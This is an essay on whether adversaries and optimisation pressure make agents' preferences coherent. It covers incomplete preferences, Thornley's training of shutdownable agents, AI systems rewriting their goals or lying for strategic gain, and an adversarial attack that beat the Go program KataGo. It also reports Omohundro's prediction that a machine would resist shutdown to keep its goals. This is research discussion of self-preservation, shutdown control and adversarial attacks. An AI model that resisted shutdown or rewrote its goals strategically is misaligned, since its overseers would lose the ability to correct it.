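Thornley argues that the rule would never make her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and she prefers Y. The rule could force her to take Z only if Y was worse than X. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. She would have turned down X knowing that both later options were worse, which someone who looks ahead would not do.

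Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, these arguments don't show that it must satisfy the other axioms either. However, an agent with cyclic strict preferences can still be exploited unless it is resolute.

Sami Petersen formalized the remedy in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He assumes only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity when preferences are incomplete. An agent counts as invulnerable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss and it never ends up with one that its preferences merely allow. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that its preferences currently permit, discards any that were worse than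 another of these plans at an earlier point, and picks freely among the rest.

Petersen considered three kinds of planner. Naive planners choose the plan that looks best at each step, so they may revise an earlier one. He proved that the rule protects them as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do afterwards. Sophisticated planners predict their own later choices and work backwards, and the rule protects them even without that condition. Resolute planners need no separate proof, since they never abandon the plan they judged acceptable at the start.

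### Would the gaps close by themselves?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences are unstable even if nobody can pump them. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
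| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. As a pair, they therefore have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose David and John have mushroom on ten evenings and are offered anchovy, and have anchovy on another ten and are offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, they eat mushroom ten times and anchovy ten times, which is worth 40 to David and 30 to John. If both give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy ten times and pepperoni ten times, which is worth 50 to David and 40 to John. Both gain, and the pair now has a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

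If the pepperoni offer came on 20 evenings instead of ten, David would gain nothing from this deal because he would lose too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery in which David gives up his veto with probability one half. The pair then expects to eat as much anchovy as before and to have pepperoni instead of mushroom on ten evenings, so each of them again expects to gain 10. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to complete its preferences, by contract or by modifying itself.

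Wentworth and Lorell also point out a weakness in their argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they looked ahead while trading, John could accept anchovy tonight in the hope of pepperoni tomorrow. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this mixture of foresight and short-sightedness is realistic when a designer or a training process improves an agent that doesn't plan ahead. In a discussion of his own post, Petersen objected that they had also assumed a particular way of handling gaps in preferences, in which the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent that follows Petersen's rule instead can swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two.

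Wentworth raises a different worry in his reply to Petersen. An agent that follows the rule picks a plan at the start, and he says it then behaves as if it had whatever complete preferences fit that plan. Petersen calls the gradual closing of gaps in preferences through repeated choice "trammelling", and Wentworth thinks the rule merely "frontloads all the trammelling".

Petersen answers by distinguishing what an agent chooses from what it was free to choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. The difference would show up in other choices. Suppose the undecided woman picks nursing over carpentry with the raise. If she were indifferent between them, she would always take nursing with ten pounds extra over that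 carpentry job. Since she has a gap, she might take either. A single career fits some complete ranking, but her choices would not if we could offer her the jobs again and again.

The harder case is an agent that encounters options it had never thought of. Petersen proved that unexpected choices close no gaps in the agent's preferences unless they involve new options. New options can close some gaps, but only up to a limit. Suppose someone can rank jobs within carpentry, within nursing and within teaching, but can't compare jobs from different professions. However many unexpected choices she faces, there will always be at least three options among which the rule leaves her free to choose. Petersen proved this only for cases without chance events.

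Petersen's argument about exploitation is stronger, because an agent that follows his rule doesn't lose money to the adversary even if Wentworth describes its behaviour correctly. Their underlying disagreement was about whether gaps in its preferences could make an AI system willing to let people switch it off. That depends heavily on what the agent does after it has picked a plan, which their exchange didn't settle.

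Ordinary trade can also hide gaps in preferences. Suppose a friend offers someone either a violin worth $900 or a painting worth $1,000, and she can't decide between them. If she can easily sell the painting, she should take it, because she can then buy the violin and have $100 left over. Her choices among things she can buy and sell will follow their prices, so her preferences will look complete even if they aren't. This requires a market but no adversary, and it doesn't affect gaps between things she can't sell.

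### Training agents to have gaps

Some researchers are training AI agents to have incomplete preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes that an agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer a more successful long run to a less successful one, but would have no preference between a long run and a short one. He proves that, under certain further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to make an early or a late shutdown more likely. He argues that it would then have no reason to resist being switched off.

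The training method rewards the agent for varying its run length. Developers put the agent in the same situation many times, without letting it tell the rounds apart, and reduce its reward each time it repeats a run length. Suppose there are ten rounds with one coin in each, and every earlier choice of the same length reduces a coin's value by 10 per cent. An agent that always chooses the long run earns about 6.5. One that picks long or short with equal probability earns about 8.0 on average. The best policy is therefore to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

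The researchers measure this randomness by its entropy,

$$-\sum_{l}P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability that the agent chooses length $l$. With two lengths, the score is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid world. The agents learned to vary how long their runs lasted and to collect coins effectively within each length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this training method to deep reinforcement learning agents and large language models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agents in grid worlds came close to the best possible scores on both measures. Cullen and colleagues found that, in tests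 unlike the training tasks, the method roughly halved the probability that a model would influence its own shutdown and nearly eliminated the cases in which such influence was most likely.

The sign of a gap is that the agent keeps choosing randomly between lengths after one of them becomes slightly more rewarding. Random choice alone doesn't prove a gap, because an indifferent agent might also toss a coin. The experiments also provide little evidence about adversarial selection, since the developers rewarded the agents for this pattern and no trader tried to exploit it. They show that, at least in simple settings, training can produce capable agents that don't behave as if they had a single ranking of all options. Anyone who expects adversaries to close such gaps has to explain how adversaries would profit from an agent that has gaps but follows Thornley's rule.

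### Continuity

Continuity is the only axiom for which nobody has found a money pump. According to Bales, the closest thing to one is an argument that an agent violating continuity will pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk.

Take someone who would never cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, however tiny the chance that a car would kill her. Let $A$ be having the ten dollars, $B$ having nothing, and $C$ death. She prefers $B$ to every gamble between $A$ and $C$. Now let $A^-$ be having 9.99 dollars, which she still prefers to nothing. Then

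$$A \succ A^- \succ B \succ pA+(1-p)C \quad \text{for every } p<1$$

where $\succ$ means that she prefers what stands on the left. If she has ten dollars and a one-in-ten risk of death, she will pay a penny to remove the risk. She will also pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, or any smaller one.

This may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because she gets a slightly better chance of survival, which she values more than the penny. A coherent person who valued her life at more than ten billion dollars would also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, so in practice a trader could hardly tell the two apart.

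Bales doubts that an adversary could easily ruin her by selling her one small reduction in risk after another. In his example, an AI system assigns infinite value to some outcome, and an adversary promises to bring it about for 100 pounds. The system would have to consider whether he was lying, and whether it could do more to bring the outcome about by spending the money elsewhere. If the adversary creates the danger himself and then charges for removing it, he is making a threat, and threats also work on agents that satisfy all four axioms.

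Some researchers even want AI systems to violate continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, including any wish to switch it off. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for even a small loss of another. A machine with such utilities could put obeying a shutdown command above any amount of success at its task. An adversary might still trick the machine with a false command, but its refusal to trade obedience for success wouldn't by itself expose it to a money pump.

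### Does coherence predict anything?

Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function applies even to agents that seem to lose money by trading in a circle. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get an apple back. This agent may value a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second, and an apple most at the third, in which case its preferences aren't circular. If an agent's whole history counts as the outcome, this agent is coherent, like Shah's twitching creature, and so is every other agent. We then can't predict anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

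To predict what an agent will do, one has to limit which utility functions it might have. Bales adds that one must also limit its beliefs, since someone who buys a worthless lottery ticket might be maximising expected utility if they are convinced the ticket will win. He suggests studying current training methods for clues about what future systems will value, or assuming that their utility functions will be fairly simple. But then much of the prediction comes from these assumptions, and coherence contributes less than it first seemed to.

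Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) argues that agents don't become coherent by acquiring arbitrary utility functions. Suppose an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. If it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will also waste fewer balls, so it will be better at getting roughly what it already wanted. Grace presents this as plausible without proving it, but it fits how people usually correct inconsistencies.

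Another answer is that adversaries determine which description of the outcomes matters. Like the agent that edits itself to enjoy paying, the fruit buyer still runs out of pennies, even under a generous interpretation of its choices. To predict selection, one can therefore describe outcomes by the resources that agents need and adversaries can take. Under this description, coherence does rule out repeatedly paying to return to the same holdings. But the prediction doesn't extend to things that nobody can take from the agent, such as its preferences between distant futures.

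### What a perfect adversary would leave behind

An adversary can select only for choices that avoid sure losses in the trades it can offer. Expected utility maximisers make such choices, so the adversary earns nothing from them. The same is true of an agent with incomplete preferences if it remembers what it has turned down, and of an agent with circular preferences if it sticks to its plans.

Which kind of agent becomes common would then depend on how much memory, computation or training each one needs. Filling every gap in an agent's preferences over a thousand options may require settling up to half a million comparisons, many of which will never matter. Thornley's rule leaves the gaps in place but requires a record of everything the agent has refused. A utility function needs no such record, and a designer who can write down the function gets all the comparisons at once. If advanced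 AI agents turn out to be expected utility maximisers, it may be because a utility function keeps choices consistent with little memory, computation or training, and not because adversaries eliminated all the alternatives.

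## Can adversaries favour distorted or unpredictable preferences?

Adversaries ruin agents that accept sure losses, but they can also reward some odd traits. An agent may be safer if it wants revenge whatever the consequences, acts at random, or sincerely believes its own boasts. If such agents are incoherent, then adversaries sometimes select for incoherence, the opposite of what Omohundro described. Most such agents are coherent, however, though they don't want what he would have predicted.

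### Revenge at a loss

The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), imagined a man with a 200-dollar briefcase that someone else covets. If a thief takes it, the owner can get it back by going to court, but he will lose a day's earnings, worth 300 dollars. An owner who cares only about money will let the thief keep it, and a thief who knows this will steal it. Now suppose that the owner would enjoy seeing the thief in jail as much as he would enjoy $v$ dollars. He will go to court if

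$$v-300>-200$$

which means that $v$ has to be more than 100. A thief who knows that the owner is this vengeful will leave the briefcase alone.

The taste for revenge helps an owner only if thieves can recognise it. Let $r$ be the probability that they do, and suppose vengeful owners are so rare that a thief steals from everyone he doesn't recognise as vengeful. On average, a vengeful owner loses $300(1-r)$ dollars to each thief he meets, and an ordinary owner loses 200. The vengeful owner does better if $r$ is above one third. If $r$ were only one fifth, a vengeful owner would lose 240 dollars on average, and selection would work against him.

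Frank thought emotions solve this problem. Anger makes people pursue a thief at a loss, guilt makes them keep promises they could profitably break, and both show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that students who had talked with each other for half an hour could predict better than chance who would cooperate in a one-off game where cheating paid. They tested for honesty rather than vengefulness, but the result is some evidence that strangers can read each other's motives.

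A man who always values punishing a thief at 150 dollars can satisfy all four axioms. He would spend 300 dollars to recover 200, which looks wasteful only if nothing but money counts. For money pumps, counting resources was a good way to predict which agents survive, whatever they claimed to enjoy. Here the count must also include the losses he avoids because his willingness to punish deters thieves.

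An owner with no taste for revenge could get the same protection by resolving in advance to go to court and then doing so. Resolute choice of this kind also lets an agent keep circular preferences without losing money to a trader. So if thieves favour resolute people, they make it safer to have incoherent preferences about other things.

Carl Shulman applied the same idea to machines in a point about retribution, which Omohundro reported in his AGI-08 talk. Omohundro predicted that an AI system will protect its utility function from change, but he allowed three exceptions: retribution, a utility function that refers to itself, and one so large that the system wants the storage space back. He called all three "odd cases". That seems right for the last two, but retribution matters wherever agents of similar strength threaten each other, which is also where adversaries matter most.

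### When others can see what you want

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied a general version of this problem in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, random pairs of agents play a game. Each agent pursues whatever it wants, but the payoffs of the game determine how many offspring it has. If the agents can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the payoffs, meaning that neither agent could have got a higher payoff by acting differently. If they can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give them a higher payoff if both used it.

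In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing. Defectors do best when preferences are hidden. But if agents can see each other's preferences, an agent that prefers to cooperate with its own kind and defect against everyone else gets 3 from its own kind and 1 from the rest. Defectors never get more than 1, so even a few of these cooperators will outbreed them.

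Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, report that when preferences are visible, evolution destabilises purely self-interested agents "in virtually all games". They find that evolution favours such agents only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya assumed that every agent maximises expected utility, so their results concern what agents want and not whether they are coherent. Von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, dropped that assumption and found a case in which incoherent agents do better. He considered a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10. Two agents then do best if each cooperates with probability two thirds, which gives them an average of

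$$\tfrac49\cdot 3+\tfrac29\cdot 10+\tfrac29\cdot 0+\tfrac19\cdot 1\approx 3.67$$

Steady cooperation would give them only 3. But an expected utility maximiser will mix like this only if it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, in which case it is equally willing to cooperate every time. Suppose a newcomer cooperates two thirds of the time and the others, being indifferent, always cooperate in return. The newcomer gets 5.33 on average and the others get 2. No population of expected utility maximisers is stable in this game.

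Von Widekind's stable agent is indifferent among all probabilities of cooperating up to two thirds when its partner cooperates with probability two thirds, but it likes higher probabilities less. The newcomer can then get no more than 3.67 from it. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, but they violate independence. Since it likes certain defection as much as the two-thirds mixture, independence requires it to like certain cooperation equally well, but it likes certain cooperation less.

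This is a counterexample to the idea that exploitation always favours coherence, but it depends on strong assumptions. The agents know each other's preferences perfectly, and the newcomer profits only if the others happen to settle their indifference in his favour, which the model allows but doesn't require. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that models of this type usually assume that agents always play a Nash equilibrium of whatever they want. Also, if von Widekind's agent tosses a weighted coin and the result is to cooperate, it would then rather defect, so a trader could charge it for another toss unless, like the birds that nested in the valley or on the hill, it sticks to the first.

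### Heads or tails

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the coins match, and the other wins a dollar if they don't. If a player shows heads with probability $p$ and his opponent knows it, the opponent can win an average of

$$|2p-1|$$

dollars a round. Someone who shows heads 60 per cent of the time loses 20 cents a round. Only a player who shows heads exactly half the time, in no order that his opponent can guess, loses nothing.

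This player always prefers more money to less, though his preferences seem unstable to an observer because he picks heads in one round and tails in the next when nothing else has changed. If his opponent also shows heads half the time, heads and tails have the same expected payoff, so either choice maximises expected utility and violates no axiom. If his opponent can work out $p$ and respond to it, the player's real options are the different values of $p$, and choosing one half, the best of them, violates no axiom either.

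Some professional athletes are good at being unpredictable. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks in football and found that players scored about equally often whichever side they chose, and that their earlier kicks didn't help predict the next one. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) found that top tennis players also won about equally often with serves to either side, but switched sides too often to be random. Some moths fly in erratic loops when a bat comes close, which makes them harder to catch.

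Random behaviour can arise without an adversary. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, point out that reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, take random actions to explore their options. They say this seems irrational but helps the system get more reward.

Randomness doesn't protect an agent from every adversary either. Tossing a coin helps in matching pennies because the opponent loses his advantage when he can't guess the next move. But the woman who couldn't choose between nursing and carpentry lost about 250 pounds a year by tossing a coin over each offer. Her trader gained on average, so he didn't need to predict any single toss.

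Unpredictable agents may still hide real incoherence. A trader has to infer circular preferences from an agent's choices, and random choices make this harder. In the earlier model, if randomness doubled what exploiters spend on each search, the equilibrium share of incoherent people would rise from 20 to 40 per cent. Penalty takers don't face many traders who exploit circular preferences, but an agent that has to bargain and compete at the same time might benefit from hiding its incoherence this way.

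### Believing your own lies

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that natural selection may favour self-deception because it makes people better at deceiving others. Unlike a liar, someone who believes his own false claim doesn't have to remember the truth, suppress it or hide his nerves.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested this idea in two experiments with a total of 688 participants. In one experiment, after a difficult test, they told half of the participants that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. These participants became more overconfident than the other half, even in private estimates they gave before meeting anyone. The researchers also raised some people's confidence by giving them imprecise feedback about their scores, and these people were then more persuasive. So a chance to profit from persuasion can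 distort people's beliefs, and the distortion can help them earn money, at least in laboratory interactions lasting a few minutes.

However, people are poor at catching ordinary liars. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. If liars are this safe, they gain little by fooling themselves, and they may be worse off whenever they act on a false belief. William von Hippel and Trivers (2011) replied that in most such experiments the liars are strangers to their judges, have little at stake and can't be questioned. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't show that our ancestors caught liars often enough for selection to produce self-deception.

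A man who sincerely overrates his test score has a false belief, but his preferences may still be coherent. An adversary can profit by betting against him, but this isn't a money pump. Von Hippel and Trivers also thought that people may keep the truth outside consciousness, which could make them incoherent. Suppose the man will pay 80 cents in company for a ticket worth a dollar if he scored above average, but will sell the same ticket for 50 cents at home. Someone who sells him the ticket in company and buys it back at home earns 30 cents, even though the man has learned nothing new about his score. If his confidence in company makes him persuasive enough, what he gains from it can outweigh the 30 cents he loses.

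### An AI that changes its goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI system could have many strategic reasons to change its goals. It would do so if it expected the change to serve its present goals, if it cared how other agents treated it, and if those agents could at least partly observe its utility function. A system far more powerful than all others could ignore them and keep its goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Miller and colleagues think the thesis fails when a system has strong rivals, because a more intelligent system will see more ways to gain by changing its goals.

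Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, rewarding her would produce no more paperclips, so she doesn't believe the promise. If the machine visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, she can trust it, and it ends up with more paperclips. Similarly, a machine that hates getting less than 80 dollars when splitting 100 will probably get 80 from an ordinary bargainer, though two such machines would get nothing from each other.

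Complete honesty can be a disadvantage, though. In another of their examples, a machine has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the fields if they aren't sure which it is. A machine that can't lie will say when its castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If a machine loses 20 units in a raid and 100 if its castle is destroyed, the honest machine loses 50 on average. A known liar loses 20, because attackers can't be sure about its castle and always raid the fields.

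In one of their examples, a machine that wants paperclips and expects enemies gives itself a strong dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

In all these examples the machine can be coherent before and after the change, but a series of changes can still go badly wrong. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, with both agreeing to value the two products equally. A third machine, which wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave them with 40 of each product, while surrender would mean 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. If each item is worth half a unit of utility, war is worth 40 and surrender 50, so they surrender. The paperclip maximiser has accepted two changes that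 each looked good at the time, and it now works against its only original goal.

This resembles a money pump, but the machine loses only when judged by its original preferences. It also didn't know that the third machine was coming, and any agent can lose when it is surprised. It could have protected itself by requiring every later change to also serve its original goal. But Miller and colleagues point out that the thumbtack maximiser may not trust its ally's new preference for thumbtacks if the next change could easily erase it.

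The difficulty throughout this argument is that a system that can rewrite its goals can later rewrite them again, or hide a virus in its own code that will restore the old ones. Other agents will therefore want proof that a change is permanent, and the system may have to spend resources searching for traps that its earlier self left. Miller and colleagues argue from examples and don't estimate how often such proof would be possible. Without it, a system might do better to build a reputation, although they point out that others will trust its reputation less if it can rewrite itself after cheating.

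In their most extreme scenario, many equally advanced systems compete for scarce resources, and even a slight disadvantage is fatal. Each system gains by giving more weight to whatever makes it a better ally or a more frightening enemy. Unless the systems agree on a limit, the survivors will have given up almost everything else they wanted. They may all converge on nearly the same goals, or on a stable mixture of types, such as aggressive and passive ones.

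### Coherent, but about what?

These examples do little to weaken Omohundro's claim that adversaries favour coherence. The vengeful owner, the penalty taker and the machine that hates breaking promises can all be expected utility maximisers. The exceptions are von Widekind's agent and the man who holds one set of beliefs in company and another at home, and we don't know how common such agents are outside models and thought experiments.

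They do require a change to the second premise, that selection removes what adversaries exploit. Earlier, the advantage of coherence was $pL-c$, the expected loss to exploiters minus the cost of being coherent. If an incoherent trait also brings a benefit $b$, perhaps because it makes its owner more persuasive, the advantage becomes

$$s=pL-c-b$$

Adversaries can increase both $L$ and $b$, so more of them won't always mean more coherence.

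The examples are a bigger problem for Omohundro's other prediction, that a machine will keep the goals it started with. He expected a chess machine to resist being switched off because its goal would still be to win at chess. If strong rivals can read its utility function, it might instead become a perfectly coherent machine whose main goals are to keep its promises and punish its enemies, with chess a lesser goal.

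## Do AI agents face comparable selection?

Adversaries can make a population more coherent only if its members differ, pass their differences on, meet exploiters often enough, lose something that matters when exploited, and save at least as much by being coherent as they give up. AI agents get most of their preferences from training, usually before they meet anyone trying to exploit them. Whether they face comparable selection therefore depends first on what developers do to a system, and then on what happens once people use it.

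### What training changes and what it keeps

| Process | What varies | What lasts | Adversary | What the adversary attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from text | Small changes to one network | Changes that improve predictions | None | Nothing |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent's actions | Actions that earned more reward | Usually none | Usually nothing |
| Self-play | Strategies in a game | Strategies that beat a copy of the agent | The copy | Bad moves |
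| Adversarial training and red-teaming | Responses to attacks | Responses that withstand them | People or programs paid or trained to find failures | Mostly errors and broken rules |
| Developers' choice of models | Versions and training methods | Those that score well or sell | Rival firms, indirectly | Market share |
| Competition after release | Agents and the tools they use | Agents that people keep paying for | Sellers, fraudsters, other agents | Anything profitable, including preferences |

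A language model first learns to predict text. An algorithm works out how each of the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) contributed to a prediction error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Nobody tries to exploit the model at this stage. The text comes from people, many of whom choose inconsistently in cases like Allais's. The model has to reproduce their inconsistencies to predict their writing well, so this stage may teach it some incoherence.

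In reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 10 for reaching the exit and loses 1 for each step. Walking round a three-step loop on the way loses it 3, so training makes the loop rarer. This selection is non-adversarial and affects only preferences that change the reward in training. If no task involves paying for coffee, the agent's circular preferences about coffee can survive.

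Self-play does include an adversary, since the agent competes against a copy of itself. In theory, idealised versions of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, an agent can go round in circles and forget how to beat its earlier versions. If it always plays rock, its copy learns to play paper, then scissors becomes the best reply, and then rock again. One remedy is to train against all earlier versions, but this wastes many games on weak opponents. Another is to choose an earlier version $B$ with probability

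$$\frac{f(P[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_C f(P[A\text{ beats }C])}$$

where $A$ is the agent in training and $f$ can give more weight to opponents that $A$ finds difficult. With $f(x)=1-x$, an agent that beats one old version 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent will play the harder one in five games out of six. The circle here is in which strategy beats which. The agent prefers winning to losing throughout.

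An adversary in training can also fail to expose weaknesses. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger sets programming tasks for a solver. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver succeeds less often, but a penalty if the solver never succeeds. If the solver gets eight attempts at a task it completes 10 per cent of the time, there is a 43 per cent chance that it fails all of them, so the challenger should set an easier task. But a sufficiently intelligent challenger can achieve the success rate that maximises its reward by setting tasks from which the solver learns nothing useful, and the solver then stops improving.

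When developers choose between finished versions, chance can hide small weaknesses, much as genetic drift hides them from natural selection. Suppose a developer compares two versions on 1,000 independent tasks, and each completes about 80 per cent. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.8\times0.2}{1000}}\approx 1.8\text{ percentage points}$$

If incoherence makes one version fail one more task in a thousand, the developer won't notice. The developer would need 320,000 tasks just to reduce the standard error to the size of that effect.

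After release, AI agents may be more attractive targets than people, because thousands of copies can share the same weakness. The coffee drinker had only 100 units to lose, so it wasn't worth it for a trader to spend 120 learning her tastes. If a thousand copies of an AI agent shared those tastes and had 100 units each, spending the same 120 could bring in nearly 100,000. The trader could also run a copy privately and practise on it. A developer, however, can correct every copy at once. If all the copies are identical, they are equally coherent, so adversaries can't select among them. The population then becomes more coherent only if the developer changes the agent or customers switch to another one.

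### The case from optimisation pressure

The total effort that goes into an advanced system might make it coherent even without adversaries at every stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, developed this argument from Omohundro's work and called one essay on it *Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent*. Bales reconstructs the argument using three sources of optimisation pressure. People will work hard to make systems more capable. The most capable systems will attract money, users and further work, while others fall out of use. And AI systems will help to improve AI, for example by generating training data or discovering better training methods. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, all three pressures should tend to remove them.

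This version doesn't require a system to rewrite itself, and Bales isn't sure we should expect systems to do that. He accepts that more optimisation pressure will probably make systems less exploitable, but he doubts that they will stop being exploitable.

Bales begins with organisations that remain exploitable despite strong competition. Suppose a company's board must choose between three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, so its preferences form a cycle even though each director's are consistent. A democracy's preferences can form the same cycle over time if one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Yet many successful companies decide by majority vote, and many countries remain democracies. Bales infers that being exploitable does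 them little harm, or that voting has benefits that make up for the harm.

He calls these arguments "handwavey", and the board example is limited because a consultant who charged for each change of plan wouldn't make much money. The directors would remember what they had already paid for, and many boards are reluctant to reopen a decision. Memory and resolute choice protect the board without making its preferences coherent. This still supports Bales's conclusion, since an AI agent could protect itself in the same ways with little effort.

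Bales next argues that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. If an AI system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. He leaves open whether AI adversaries would find exploitation easier, for instance by reading another system's code.

Even an exploiter who could run a money pump may have other methods. Employers exploit workers through economic power or threats, fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than others, and states threaten to invade. If an adversary who finds no circular preferences simply turns to fraud, coherence has saved its owner nothing. Suppose a fraction $q$ of exploiters would take just as much by other means. With $p$ the chance of meeting an exploiter, $L$ the loss and $c$ the cost of coherence, coherence is worthwhile only if

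$$(1-q)\,pL>c$$

For an agent with a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 units to exploiters, coherence would be worth up to 10 units if no exploiter had an alternative, but only up to 2 if four in five did.

Making a system coherent also takes work that could instead make it better at, say, understanding financial markets, which might protect its money more effectively. Bales admits that enough optimisation pressure could eventually improve everything at once, but he isn't convinced that developers will apply that much.

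Coherence also takes computation. To maximise expected utility exactly, an agent has to consider every state of the world that it distinguishes, and $n$ yes-or-no facts give $2^n$ possible states. Thirty facts give about a billion states, and three hundred give about $2\times10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that only behaved as if it maximised expected utility would still have to solve this problem somehow. It can make the problem manageable by ignoring detail or approximating, so Bales thinks that coherence uses up resources, but not that the difficulty rules it out.

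He also describes a problem that arises when one AI system trains its successor. If the first system has circular preferences, any coherent successor will lack one of them, and may use resources in a way that conflicts with its predecessor's preferences.

Bales concludes that these costs probably outweigh the benefits of full immunity. He still expects exploitability to push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. For example, a system might behave like an expected utility maximiser in most of its dealings with people, because this would protect it from the forms of exploitation that people can use. It might also be more coherent in situations that resemble its training.

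A reader of Thornley's essay on coherence theorems asked who would money-pump a superintelligence. The reader suggested financial markets or negotiations with people, but doubted that a system would extend what it learned there to all its preferences. One reply was that nobody expects perfect coherence. The usual prediction is only that a system will be coherent enough that people can't rely on its incoherence to switch it off.

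That prediction is weaker than Omohundro's, and selection by adversaries gives it only limited support. Adversaries could make a trading system very careful about money without affecting its preferences about being switched off, because it doesn't face thousands of trades that involve those preferences. The people who might exploit inconsistencies in them are those trying to shut the system down, and they may not try often enough to train it.

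### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Bales's argument concerns how much pressure developers will apply. It is also unclear how thoroughly a given amount of pressure will remove weaknesses, and the game of Go offers a test. Two players compete to surround territory with stones, and whatever one wins the other loses. Programs trained by playing against themselves are far stronger than any person, so one might expect them to have few weaknesses.

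*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo and let the adversary use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The number of "visits", or search steps, per move measures how far KataGo looks ahead.

The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

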